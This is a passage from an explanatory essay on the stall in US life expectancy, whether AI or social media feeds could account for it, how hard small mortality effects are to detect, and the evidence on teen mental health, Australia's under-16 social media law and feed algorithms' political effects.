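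The comparison holds drug death rates at their 2010 level but assumes that cardiovascular death rates would have kept falling as before. If Mehta and colleagues had held both constant, cardiovascular disease would have explained none of the stall, because its death rates were still falling slightly after 2010. Continuing the earlier trend is the better choice, because a stall is the absence of expected progress. Doing so for both causes would strengthen the conclusion that cardiovascular disease contributed more than drugs, because drug deaths were already rising before 2010 and part of their later rise would count as expected. The researchers also halved the assumed decline in cardiovascular deaths, and cardiovascular disease still contributed more.

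Other researchers had blamed drugs for the fall in life expectancy between 2014 and 2015. Both findings can be right. Cardiovascular progress had already slowed by 2014, so comparing 2014 with 2015 can't reveal the slowdown. Drugs can explain the one-year fall even if they explain little of the earlier stall.

The same method works for age groups. In *The “double jeopardy” of midlife and old age mortality trends*, Abrams, Myrskylä and Mehta (2023) extended the 2000–2009 decline in deaths from all causes to 2019. If that decline had continued, life expectancy at 25 would have been 1.2 years higher for women and 2.1 years higher for men. If it had continued only for people aged 65 and over, the gains would have been 0.9 years for women and 1.3 years for men. They estimate that the slowdown led to about 388,000 extra deaths in 2019. Based on their breakdown by sex, about 300,000 of those deaths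 were at 65 or over and about 85,000 were between 25 and 64.

A published reply argues, in the words of its title, that *Working-age mortality is still an important driver of stagnating life expectancy*. The same figures give that view some support. When Abrams and colleagues counted years of life lost instead of deaths, which gives more weight to people who die young, the share from people aged 65 and over fell from 76% to 55% for men and from 81% to 61% for women.

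### Ages, years and generations

Demographers use the term period effect for a change in everyone's death rates at a particular date, as happened in the pandemic. A cohort effect is a lifelong difference in death rates between people born in different years or decades, for example because some generations took up smoking more often than others. Separating the two would help here, since an influence that arrived around 2010 should show up mainly as a period effect.

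The difficulty is that a person's age, the calendar year and their year of birth are not three independent facts. Anyone who knows two of them can work out the third:

cohort = period − age.

Suppose that death rates rise by 9% with each year of age and fall by 1% with each calendar year, with no difference between generations. (These percentages are changes in the logarithm of the death rate, so they add up exactly.) Now suppose instead that death rates rise by 8% with each year of age, that each generation's rate is 1% lower than that of the generation born a year earlier, and that calendar years make no difference. Medicine is improving for everybody in the first account, whereas in the second it is not improving and healthier generations are replacing less healthy ones. Because both accounts give the same death rate for every age in every year, no quantity of death records could show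 which is right.

We can add any number s to the yearly slopes for age and cohort, and subtract s from the slope for period, without changing any prediction. *Some simulations of age-period-cohort analysis applying Bayesian regularization* sets out the algebra. To choose one answer, researchers need an assumption from outside the data, such as how fast the risk of death rises with age.

The problem affects only steady trends, and *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* explains that departures from a straight line can be attributed to age, date or year of birth. If death rates stop falling in 2010 at ages 40, 60 and 80, the change is tied to the date. If they stop falling for 40-year-olds in 1990, 50-year-olds in 2000 and 60-year-olds in 2010, the change follows people born around 1950.

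The US data contain both kinds of bend. *Insights into US life expectancy stagnation from birth cohort mortality dynamics* (Abrams, Bramajo and colleagues, 2026) examined deaths from 1979 to 2023 among people born between the 1890s and the 1980s. It used Lexis diagrams, which plot calendar year against age so that each generation moves along a diagonal. Death rates generally improved with each generation up to those born in the 1950s and generally worsened after that. Americans born after 1970 had worse death rates in young adulthood and middle age from cardiovascular disease, cancer and external causes, which include overdoses and homicide. Progress also slowed around 2010 for nearly every generation of adults then alive, mainly because of cardiovascular disease.

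Abrams and colleagues conclude that no single cause or type of time effect accounts for the stall. This revises the emphasis of the 2020 paper, which shares three authors with this one, but doesn't contradict it, because cardiovascular disease still dominates the slowdown after 2010. The finding concerns medical causes of death, so a single social change could in principle have raised deaths from several diseases at once. The University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB), where the senior author works, notes that the study didn't look for underlying causes.

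### Whether AI could be responsible

Chatbots came too late to start the stall, but they could have affected death rates since 2022. Life expectancy rose to a record 79 years in 2024 as their use spread, but this is only weak evidence that they did no harm. The previous peak, in 2014, was just under 79 years, according to CBS News' *Life expectancy in U.S. hit record high of 79 years in 2024*. If life expectancy had grown at its old pace from 2019, it would have reached about 79.7 by 2024, so the record was still below that baseline.

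The record doesn't show a benefit from AI either. Mehta, Polizzi and colleagues compared death rates for 17 causes between 2019 and 2024 and found that most had risen during the pandemic and then returned to about their earlier level. Drug deaths, for example, rose from 22.8 per 100,000 in 2019 to 33.7 in 2022, then fell to 24.0 in 2024. The recent fall coincided with fentanyl, the opioid behind most overdoses, becoming less available. Cancer was one of the few causes with a clearly lower death rate than in 2019, and its rate had been falling almost continuously throughout.

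The figures improved again in 2025, when the age-adjusted death rate fell by 4.6% to the lowest on record. Some of that fall may come from a change in how the Census Bureau estimates the population, and that part could not be credited to AI. Dividing deaths by death rates gives the population that Ahmad and colleagues used, in which the number of Americans aged 85 and over grew by about 9% in a single year. If it had grown by 4%, as the same calculation gives for the year before, the death rate in this age group would have fallen by about 3% instead of 8%.

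Feed algorithms are a more serious candidate because they existed in the 2010s. But almost four in five of the excess deaths in 2019 were among people aged 65 or over, so feeds could explain most of the stall only if they caused deaths mainly among older people, who used social media much less than younger adults did. Feeds might have affected older people indirectly, through their families or through politics, but we'd then expect a larger effect on the heaviest users, unless their youth protected them.

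Feeds would also have had to quickly slow progress against cardiovascular disease. They might plausibly do so by making people more sedentary or stressed, but heart disease usually takes decades to develop. Mehta and colleagues cite surveys in which Americans' cholesterol did not worsen between 1999 and 2014 and their blood pressure was fairly stable up to 2016, though medication could have hidden some deterioration in both. They consider obesity a better candidate. It began to spread in the US in the mid-1980s, earlier than in other rich countries, so it had time to damage hearts by 2010. The US had also cut smoking earlier than European countries, and may have already gained most of the benefit while they were still improving.

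International comparisons also weaken the feed explanation. PRB's *Progress Stalled* reports that gains before 2020 were slowest in the US, the UK, Canada, the Netherlands and Germany, while Japan, South Korea and Denmark kept improving steadily. All of these countries had smartphones and social media. *Cardiovascular Mortality Gap* (Acosta, Mehta and colleagues, 2022) found that cardiovascular progress stalled earlier and more sharply in the US than in 17 other countries with high life expectancy. The US stood out even more for its rise in drug deaths. According to *US exceptionalism*, these deaths at least tripled in every US age and sex group between 2000 and 2019, but stayed fairly flat in most comparable countries.

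These comparisons can't detect harm that feeds did equally in every country. But they show that something else must explain why the US fell behind, unless feeds did much more harm there.

Part of the problem also began before social media feeds existed. Arenberg, Reynolds and Stripling, in *Candidate Origins of the Recent Stagnation in Midlife Mortality*, date the end of progress in death rates among working-age Americans to around 2000. They found that progress in childhood death rates had stopped just before 1950, and that both changes began with the same generation. This suggests that something early in life, too early to involve algorithms, weakened people's health decades later.

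Feed algorithms are very unlikely to have caused most of the slowdown after 2010, which affected nearly all adults at once, but a smaller contribution is much harder to rule out. If feeds caused one in ten of the excess deaths between ages 25 and 64, that would be about 8,500 American deaths in 2019, which is a terrible harm but only 2% of the stall.

### Detecting 10,000 deaths

Suppose that AI caused 10,000 extra deaths in the US every year. The country recorded 3,072,666 deaths in 2024. If people die independently of one another and the underlying risks stay the same, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counting separate random events. Its standard deviation is the square root of the expected count:

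√3,072,666 ≈ 1,750.

Chance alone would therefore move the total by more than about 3,400 deaths in only one year in twenty. An extra 10,000 deaths would be nearly six standard deviations, so a researcher who considered only chance would expect to detect them easily.

But the underlying risks change. Deaths fell by 18,298 in 2024 and rose by 21,927 in 2025, and both changes were more than ten times the standard deviation. Influenza and pneumonia killed 8,372 more people in 2025 than in 2024. To detect 10,000 extra deaths, a researcher would have to predict the total to within about 0.3%. Counting deaths more accurately wouldn't help, because the uncertainty is in how many deaths to expect without the extra ones.

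The same number of deaths is much easier to see in a smaller category. The table uses the counts Xu and colleagues published for 2024.

| Category | Deaths in 2024 | Poisson standard deviation | Change from 2023 | 10,000 deaths as a share of the category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All deaths | 3,072,666 | 1,750 | −18,298 | 0.3% |
| Heart disease | 683,491 | 827 | +2,510 | 1.5% |
| Suicide | 48,824 | 221 | −492 | 20% |
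| All causes, ages 15–24 | 29,953 | 173 | −3,758 | 33% |
| All causes, ages 5–14 | 5,940 | 77 | −65 | 168% |

An extra 10,000 deaths from heart disease in 2024 could easily have passed unnoticed. They would have raised the death rate from heart disease by about 1.5%, but the rate fell by 2.8% that year, so the fall would only have looked smaller. An extra 10,000 suicides would be obvious, because the number of suicides changed by only 492 in 2024 and 35 in 2025. Researchers still could not tell an effect of 300 suicides from ordinary variation, which matters for the question of whether chatbots have contributed to suicides.

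Thousands of extra deaths a year may also barely change life expectancy, although it gives more weight to early deaths. About 45 million Americans are aged 15 to 24. If 10,000 more of them died each year, a young person's chance of dying during those ten years would rise by about 1 in 450. Each person who died would lose roughly 60 years of life, so life expectancy would fall by 60/450, or 0.13 years. That might be just enough to change the published figure, which is rounded to one decimal place. The same number of extra deaths among people over 85 would lower life expectancy by only about 0.02 years, which would usually disappear in rounding.

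Small categories cause a different problem because there are so many of them. Dividing deaths by 17 causes, ten age groups and two sexes gives 340 series. A researcher who tested them all would find false alarms, as would one who searched through every brand of records software. A harm spread thinly across all 340 would also be too small to detect in any one of them.

### How researchers caught Vioxx

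A medicine has already caused harm on about this scale without anyone noticing it from national statistics. In 1999 the drug company Merck began selling rofecoxib, a painkiller for arthritis and other conditions, as Vioxx. Merck designed it to be easier on the stomach than older painkillers, but it also increased the risk of heart attacks.

The first strong evidence came from VIGOR, a randomised trial published in 2000, which compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Heart attacks occurred in 0.4% of the Vioxx group and 0.1% of the naproxen group. Merck argued that naproxen had protected people's hearts. VIGOR had no placebo group to provide a baseline, so it could show that the two drugs differed but not which of them had changed the risk. To explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent about three-quarters of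 heart attacks, a remarkably large effect for a heart drug.

A later trial, APPROVe, did have a placebo group. Merck ran it with 2,586 people to test whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events occurred in 46 people on Vioxx and 26 on placebo, roughly double the rate. These 72 events were enough to show that Vioxx raised the risk, which records of more than two million US deaths a year had not shown. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

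David Graham, of the US Food and Drug Administration, and his colleagues then estimated the total harm using the records of about 1.4 million people who had taken painkillers of this type. The records came from Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health provider. In a 2005 paper in *The Lancet*, they compared the painkillers taken by people who had serious heart disease with those taken by similar people who did not. They combined the increase in risk with national prescription figures and estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the US. About 44% of such cases are fatal nationally. If the same was true of these, Vioxx killed roughly 7,000 to 12,000 Americans a year while it was on sale.

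National cardiovascular death rates were falling quickly while Vioxx was on sale. It was sold for nearly half of 2000–2009, the period Mehta and colleagues used as their example of good progress. People looking only at the national trend would have had no reason to suspect a new cause of heart attacks.

Vioxx was easier to investigate than a feed algorithm. The same health provider had pharmacy records of who had taken the drug and at what dose, and medical records of their heart attacks. Researchers could also assign the drug at random, and people in the placebo group were not exposed to it through their friends. Social media companies record what each user saw, but not who later died, and they can't randomly assign a platform's indirect effects on a whole society. A study linking platform records to death certificates could at least test the effects of personal use.

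### When two causes are both necessary

A death certificate lists one underlying cause, so statisticians can divide all deaths among causes and the shares will add up to 100%. Social and technological causes don't divide up this way. Suppose 100 people die because they have heart disease and take an opioid, and neither alone would have killed them. Preventing the heart disease would save all 100, and so would preventing the opioid use. Each factor accounts for 100% of the deaths, so the two shares add up to 200%.

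*Opioid overdose and cardiovascular disease-related mortality* notes that cardiovascular disease often contributes to deaths from opioid overdose. Mehta and colleagues add that opioid use raises the risk of heart disease, and that social and economic despair may be a cause of both. Their calculation treats the two causes of death as separate, which is reasonable for comparing their sizes but not for predicting all the effects of ending the opioid epidemic.

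Usually each factor does some harm alone and more in combination. Imagine four possible versions of the same population.

| | No opioids | Opioids |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy hearts | 10 deaths | 30 deaths |
| Weak hearts | 20 deaths | 100 deaths |

Suppose 100 people die, and removing opioids would have saved 80 of them, while removing weak hearts would have saved 70. Removing both would have saved only 90, because the other 10 would have died anyway. If we remove opioids first, that accounts for 80 of the lives saved, and removing weak hearts accounts for the remaining 10. If we remove weak hearts first, that accounts for 70, and removing opioids accounts for 20. There is no correct way to divide the 90 between the two factors, but 80 and 70 are still the correct numbers of lives saved by removing each factor alone.

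Strong evidence for another cause therefore does not by itself reduce AI's share. Doctors could not have responded to Practice Fusion's alert if nobody had made extended-release opioids, but the alert still caused the extra prescriptions. For the same reason, the good results in Japan and Denmark don't fully rule out feed algorithms as a cause in the US. Feeds might do most of their harm in combination with something common in America and rare elsewhere, such as easy access to opioids or guns. Anyone who proposes this should name the factor so that the explanation can be tested. If it is right, deaths should have risen most among people exposed to both, and feeds should have done little damage in American states where the other factor is rare. Without a named factor, the explanation would fit any international pattern, so comparing countries could not test it.

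### When benefits and harms cancel

National totals also hide effects because good and bad ones offset each other. In 2024, deaths from Covid-19 fell by 18,506, slightly more than the fall in all deaths. Deaths from unintentional injuries, which include most overdoses, fell by another 25,249. So deaths from all other causes must have risen by about 25,000. Most of that rise reflects an older population. For example, deaths from cancer rose by 6,524, although the age-adjusted cancer death rate fell by 1.7%.

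AI could prevent some deaths and cause others. Suppose it helps doctors diagnose diseases earlier and so prevents 12,000 deaths a year among people who would live another ten years on average. Suppose it also causes 9,000 deaths a year among young people who would otherwise have lived another 55. Deaths fall by 3,000 a year, so AI appears mildly beneficial. But the country gains 120,000 years of life and loses 495,000, so life expectancy falls. You couldn't tell from either figure that AI had affected 21,000 lives, and with a different mix of ages, life expectancy might not change at all.

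A flat total is poor evidence that AI has no effect on deaths, because deaths it prevents could offset deaths it causes. Researchers would have to look for the benefit among patients whose doctors used AI and for the harm among the people most exposed to it, comparing each group with its own baseline. They would also need to report the two results separately, since the people who gain from better diagnosis may not be the people who are harmed.

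## Teenage mental health, social media and Australia's age limit

Feed algorithms can't explain much of the stall in US life expectancy, because most of the extra deaths were among older people. The algorithms are a more plausible cause of the rise in distress among teenagers, who use social media heavily. In 2011, about 8% of 12- to 17-year-olds in the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, a yearly US government survey, had had a major depressive episode in the past year. The share reached 16% in 2019, before the pandemic, and about 20% in 2021, then fell to about 15% in 2024. Researchers have argued for years about how much of the rise social media caused. In December 2025 Australia began requiring the main platforms to keep under-16s from holding accounts, which looked like a chance to find out.

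### The dispute

The psychologists Jean Twenge, in *iGen* (2017), and Jonathan Haidt, in *The Anxious Generation* (2024), argue that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the rise in teenage distress. The rise began in several countries in the early 2010s, just as most teenagers were getting smartphones, and it was largest among girls, who spend more time on social media than boys do. Twenge and Haidt also point to what phones displaced, especially sleep and time with friends in person. Haidt favours rules that apply to everyone, because he thinks a teenager who quits alone loses touch with the friends who stay. According to Education Next's *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?*, he wants parents to withhold smartphones until 14 and schools to ban phones during the day.

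The psychologists Candice Odgers, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski think the evidence is too weak for this conclusion. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Orben and Przybylski analysed surveys of 355,358 teenagers in thousands of defensible ways and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing. Odgers, reviewing Haidt's book in *Nature* in 2024, wrote that most studies had found no association, a small one or mixed results. She thinks any association may arise because teenagers who already have mental health problems use social media more, or differently.

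Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, so 0.4% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. In *Specification curve analysis shows that social media use is linked to poor mental health, especially among girls* (2022), Twenge, Haidt and colleagues object that the earlier analysis combined social media with television and girls with boys. For girls and social media alone, they find correlations of up to about 0.2, which would explain 4% of the variation. Orben also accepts that averages can hide vulnerable groups. In *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media* (2022), she, Przybylski and colleagues found that heavier use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later for girls aged around 11 to 13 and boys aged around 14 to 15.

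A larger correlation would not establish the cause. Gilbert (2026), in *Delaying children’s first use of social media may protect mental health*, describes a survey of 365 Australians aged 10 to 15 in the weeks before the new law. Those who had started using social media younger reported more anxiety and depression, while having an account was less strongly associated with these symptoms. But parents who allow social media at nine probably differ in other ways from parents who wait until thirteen, and an unhappy child may look for company online.

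A weak correlation between teenagers' social media use and poor mental health doesn't settle whether social media is harmful, because comparing heavy users with light users misses any harm that social media does to everyone, such as by changing school life.

### Screening, diagnosis and other explanations

Some of the apparent rise in teenage distress comes from changes in how doctors screen for it and how hospitals record it. In 2011 US health officials recommended yearly depression screening for teenage girls, and in 2015 hospitals switched to a new coding system that made it easier to record an injury as self-harm. Adriana Corredor-Waldron and Janet Currie (2024), in *To What Extent Are Trends in Teen Mental Health Driven by Changes in Reporting?*, found in New Jersey hospital records that suicide-related visits jumped after these changes. An analyst using an interrupted time series with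 its break in 2011 could easily have mistaken the effect of the new screening for an effect of smartphones.

Screening can't explain changes in what students report on anonymous school questionnaires. In the CDC's Youth Risk Behavior Survey, the share of high-school girls who reported persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 36% in 2011 to 57% in 2021. Girls may have become more willing to admit these feelings, or quicker to describe ordinary unhappiness in those terms. Such changes would affect suicide figures much less, and suicide did become more common among American teenagers in the 2010s. But it also became more common among American adults, and many European countries had no similar rise among teenagers, who had the same phones.

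Other possible causes include pressure at school, less unsupervised play and parents' addiction to opioids. Social media could still be a cause alongside any of these, and it could have made some of them worse. A child with nowhere to play outdoors also has more time to spend on a phone. Researchers need a natural experiment to separate these causes.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

The best natural experiment so far involves students older than the teenagers covered by Australia's age limit, and a Facebook very different from today's. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and then admitted other colleges in stages. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) matched the dates it reached 775 colleges with a national survey of students' health. They used difference-in-differences, with colleges that did not yet have Facebook as the comparison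 group.

Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread). Braghieri and colleagues put this at roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job. People can accept this estimate and still disagree about whether it is small. If scores follow a bell curve and every student's score shifts equally, a student in the middle of the distribution moves only to the 53rd percentile for poor mental health. But the share of students beyond the threshold that previously marked the worst 10% rises to 11.6%, an increase of about one-sixth.

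Because the study compares whole colleges, the estimate includes harm to students who never joined. Facebook reached more selective colleges first, so the design assumes that mental health at those colleges and the rest would have followed parallel trends without Facebook.

The result reveals little about today's feed algorithms. Facebook introduced its News Feed in September 2006, after its staged expansion across colleges was over. Before that, students mostly visited one another's profile pages on computers and saw no stream of videos from strangers. They were also adults or nearly so. The effect on a 13-year-old using TikTok could be much larger or smaller. The study does suggest that a social network can harm mental health without any algorithm choosing the posts. Braghieri and colleagues think the most likely reason is that students compared themselves unfavourably with their peers.

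### What changed in Australia

Australia's law took effect on 10 December 2025. It requires platforms including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty, and children may still view whatever a platform shows to people without accounts.

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, is following children and their parents for two years, with Stanford University's Social Media Lab as its main academic partner. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares the answers that 803 children aged 10 to 15 gave in November and December 2025, shortly before or around the time the law took effect, with their answers in March and April 2026.

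| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Agreed that most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |

The fall of 10.3 percentage points in account ownership is a net figure. About 13% of all the children lost every account they had, while 5% gained one they hadn't had before. Children who were unsure or didn't answer account for the rest of the difference. Most of those who lost their accounts kept using the platforms without one, and only 3% of all the children lost their accounts and stopped using the platforms. Children also reported using social media as often as before.

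Evading the law took little effort. Half of the children who still had an account said that a platform had not yet asked them to verify their age, and 37% had an account that listed their age as 16 or over. Only 7% mentioned a VPN. The true fall in accounts may be smaller than 10.3 points if some children hid accounts from the survey. More children also seem to have hidden their use from their parents, since the share of past-month social media users whose parents were unaware of it rose from 23% to 33%.

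Most children (65%) said the law had made no difference to them, while 20% reported a negative effect and 12% a positive one. eSafety found no change in sleep quality, self-esteem, wellbeing or psychological distress.

Later evidence also suggests weak enforcement. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a July 2026 survey of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15. Of these, 57 had lost an account, but 105 had kept or created one, so at least 26 had done both. Their daily use was similar to that of a group surveyed in February 2024. The sample is small and the baseline predates the law by nearly two years, so the study is better evidence that teenagers kept their accounts than that their use stayed the same. eSafety scheduled further surveys for June and July 2026 and for November and December. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower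 Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) was still reporting the three-month figures in late October.

### Why a small change in exposure makes a weak test

The lack of any change in wellbeing is only weak evidence against Haidt and Twenge, because the law changed so few children's exposure. The law's effect on average wellbeing is the effect on each child who loses an account multiplied by the share of children who lose one, just as AI's effect on a national average depends on the share of people affected.

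Suppose losing an account improves a child's wellbeing by 0.1 points on average. If 10.3 in every 100 children lose accounts, the average across all children improves by 0.103 × 0.1, or about 0.01 points. The survey would have to detect a change about a tenth the size of the effect on children who lose accounts.

It had no realistic chance of doing so. If the points are standard deviations, the assumed effect is slightly larger than Facebook's at the colleges. If a child's two scores also have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the average change among 803 children is about 0.035. eSafety counted a change as statistically significant only if chance would produce one that large less than 1% of the time. The average change would need to be about 0.12 to have an 80% chance of passing that threshold, so losing an account would have to improve wellbeing by more than one standard deviation.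 Detecting an average change of 0.01 would take about 110,000 children.

If losing an account has no effect, a survey like this has a 99% chance of finding no significant change. If losing an account improves wellbeing by 0.1 standard deviations, the chance is 98.7%. The likelihood ratio is so close to one that the result should barely change anyone's opinion.

Dividing the average change by 0.103 gives an estimate of the effect per affected child, but it also multiplies the uncertainty by about ten. Reducing that uncertainty requires a larger sample or better enforcement. Enforcement helps more because the number of children needed is inversely proportional to the square of the share affected. If platforms removed 80% of the accounts that children held before the law, about 42 in every 100 children would lose an account, and a sample of roughly 6,700 would be enough.

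The same arithmetic can show when a change is too large for the proposed cause to explain. The average score on eSafety's measure of distress fell from 11.4 to 10.0, although eSafety describes distress as unchanged. If the whole fall came from the 13% of children who lost all their accounts, their scores must have dropped by almost 11 points on average, nearly to zero if they started at the average. A drop that large isn't believable, so if the fall is real, something else must have caused most of it. Average wellbeing, measured on a separate scale, worsened slightly, from 18.4 to 18.0.

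An effect too small to measure could still matter if it reached many people. *Evaluation of the Social Media Minimum Age on Australian Young People*, a plan for another study, cites a preliminary estimate that account deactivations would affect about 1,194,000 young people. In an editorial summarised by BMJ Group, the public health researcher Amrit Kaur Purba separates the question of whether restricting social media helps from the question of whether Australia managed to restrict it. So far, the evidence mostly answers the second question.

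### Nobody left untreated

Even with perfect enforcement, the law's effect would be hard to measure. It applied to every Australian under 16 on the same day, so there is no region in Australia without the law to compare against.

eSafety compares the same children before and after, which removes lasting differences between them but not the effects of the calendar. The first survey came at the end of the Australian school year and the second came early in the next one. Children reported doing homework more often in the second survey, and eSafety suggests the time of year as a reason. If the calendar can change homework, it can change stress too. The first survey may also have caught children worrying about the law itself, since 44% expected it to affect them badly. One wrote that "thinking about the ban makes me anxious". A fall in distress afterwards could then be relief that little had happened.

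Teenagers just over 16 are the obvious comparison group. *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2026) used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just below a cut-off with people just above it. A boy of 15 years and 11 months should be much like one of 16 years and 1 month, except that the law restricts only the younger boy. The researchers followed 408 teenagers, but the main analysis could use only those close to their sixteenth birthday. For daily use, that left 49 below the cut-off and 38 above it. The estimated gap between the two sides was about 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −92 to +83, a range that includes almost any possible effect on daily use. The researchers had planned a sample big enough to detect a gap of 45 points and acknowledge that the study was underpowered.

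Their figures for whole age groups allow a rough difference-in-differences estimate. They asked about daily use in two ways, and the two sets of answers give quite different results.

| Share using every day | Before | Three months after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any social media, ages 14–15 | 78% | 69% | −9 |
| Any social media, ages 16 and over | 80% | 89% | +9 |
| Restricted platforms, ages 14–15 | 77% | 65% | −12 |
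| Restricted platforms, ages 16 and over | 89% | 85% | −4 |

Subtracting the older group's change gives a fall of 18 points on the first measure and 8 on the second. Half of the 18-point fall comes from a rise among older teenagers. That rise doesn't appear in their use of the restricted platforms, so it may well be noise in a group of only 100. The law probably reduced daily use among 14- and 15-year-olds somewhat, but the study is too small to establish by how much.

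A larger sample would still leave two problems. First, other things change at 16 that could affect both social media use and mental health. Teenagers reach the age of consent in most Australian states, they can start learning to drive, and some leave school. Second, anyone who had turned 16 in the three months before the follow-up had been subject to the law until their birthday. This would make a comparison of mental health less clear, though it hardly matters for a question about the past week's social media use.

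eSafety plans to compare children who lost their accounts with children who kept them. This comparison does not rely on the age cut-off, but it introduces a confounder. Children who gave their real date of birth were probably easier for platforms to identify, and they may already have been more cautious or had stricter parents.

Other countries could provide a baseline if they ran similar surveys at similar times, but some may soon have age limits of their own. Barnes and colleagues report that the UK announced plans for an under-16 restriction in June 2026, the French National Assembly had passed a limit of 15, and several other countries were considering one.

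A staged crackdown inside Australia would be more useful. If platforms introduced strict age checks in different regions on randomly chosen dates, researchers could compare regions with the checks to regions still waiting for them, as Braghieri and colleagues did with colleges. But the platforms would have to cooperate, and CNA's *Australia's social media ban turns one, but most teens are still online* (2026) reports that the government has accused them of complying slowly to discourage other countries from copying the law.

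### Other apps and other children

Children who lose access to one app can switch to another. In eSafety's survey, the share using Pinterest, which the regulator had not classed as restricted, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%, and daily online gaming rose from 26.4% to 29.0%. Use of Reddit also rose, although it is restricted. Use of AI chatbots, which may carry risks of their own, didn't change significantly. Some of these shifts may be changes in fashion. To the extent that the law caused them, its effect on wellbeing is that of swapping Snapchat for WhatsApp or a game. That effect could be close to zero even if Snapchat is harmful compared with playing outside.

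Friends who stay online are a bigger problem, because they could reverse the sign of the result. Suppose using social media lowers a child's wellbeing by 2 points, and being the only one in a group of friends without it lowers wellbeing by 3. If only one child loses their account, that child ends up 1 point worse off, but a law that removed the whole group would leave each of them 2 points better off. One parent told eSafety that their 14-year-old left Snapchat when the law began and enjoyed being disconnected, but went back after feeling excluded because friends were still there.

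This is a form of interference, and it affects ordinary experiments too. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid American adults to deactivate Facebook for four weeks and found that their wellbeing improved by about 0.09 standard deviations. Most of their friends stayed on Facebook, so the experiment couldn't show what would happen if everyone left. Haidt's argument is about everyone leaving, so a law that removes one child in ten doesn't test it.

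Interference can also benefit children who did not lose an account. The share who thought that children without social media were missing out fell from 43% to 36%, and fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed. If this made life easier for children who had never had an account, counting only those who lost accounts leaves out part of the law's effect. The change may have come more from publicity than from lost accounts, since so few children lost them.

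Barnes and colleagues expect the law to most benefit children who were too young to have started using social media, and think its full effects may not be evident for a decade. If so, the right comparison is between Australians who were about 8 when the law began and those who were already 14, with both groups measured at the same age. But the two groups will also differ in many other ways, including how much AI they grew up with.

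### Accounts and algorithms

A ban on accounts is meant to remove a whole platform at once. A child who loses an Instagram account loses private messages, followers, notifications and the chance to post, as well as the personalised feed. If wellbeing improved, we couldn't tell whether the algorithm or, as at the American colleges, comparison with friends had caused the harm. If wellbeing stayed the same, the benefit of losing a harmful feed might have been cancelled out by the loss of helpful messages.

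Losing an account doesn't necessarily end a child's exposure to recommendation algorithms either. YouTube had the largest fall in account ownership, from 33.2% to 23.3%, but the share of children who used it fell only from 78.0% to 73.6%, which was not statistically significant. Children who watch without an account can still get recommendations, though these may be less personal. On Instagram, which features heavily in worries about girls' self-image, the share of children with an account fell only from 21.6% to 19.3%, which was also not statistically significant.

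To isolate the algorithm's effect, researchers need to let people keep their accounts and change only how the platform selects and orders posts, as they have done in studies of adults' political views. For teenagers, a law aimed at the feed would be a more direct test than Australia's age limit. New York passed such a law in 2024, restricting algorithmic feeds for under-18s unless a parent consents. Researchers could compare teenagers there with teenagers in other states, provided the platforms comply and enough parents refuse consent.

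## X's feed algorithm and political opinion

Researchers have tested how feed algorithms affect adults' political views, usually by comparing the algorithm with a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. Switching Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed had no detectable effect on their politics. On X (formerly Twitter), switching users from a chronological feed to the algorithm made some of their opinions more conservative.

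### The 2020 election experiments

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023). From 24 September to 23 December 2020, they gave a random group of consenting users a chronological feed and left a control group on the usual algorithm. Under the terms of the research, Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor the findings, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, an announcement from CSMaP, a New York University lab.

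The chronological feed showed people more political and untrustworthy content, more posts from moderate friends and less uncivil content, according to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. People also engaged less with the platforms, but the researchers detected no change in polarisation or political attitudes. Other experiments in the same project had similar results. For *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, researchers removed political adverts from people's feeds for the six weeks before the election and detected no effect on turnout or opinions of the candidates.

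An effect too small for the experiment to detect could still matter. One outcome was affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The smallest change the experiment could detect was about 0.03 standard deviations, and participants had used the new feed for about six weeks, on average, when surveyed. Affective polarisation in the US grew by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, or slightly less than 0.03 a year. Even if feeds had caused all the growth in recent years, an experiment that changed them for six weeks would probably not have detected it.

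There are better reasons to doubt that feeds caused most of the rise. It began decades before social media existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it was fastest among the groups least likely to use the internet.

### A control group that changed

Meta altered its algorithm while the experiment was running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that the company made 63 emergency changes around the election, partly to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. The control group was on the algorithmic feed, so the baseline changed partway through.

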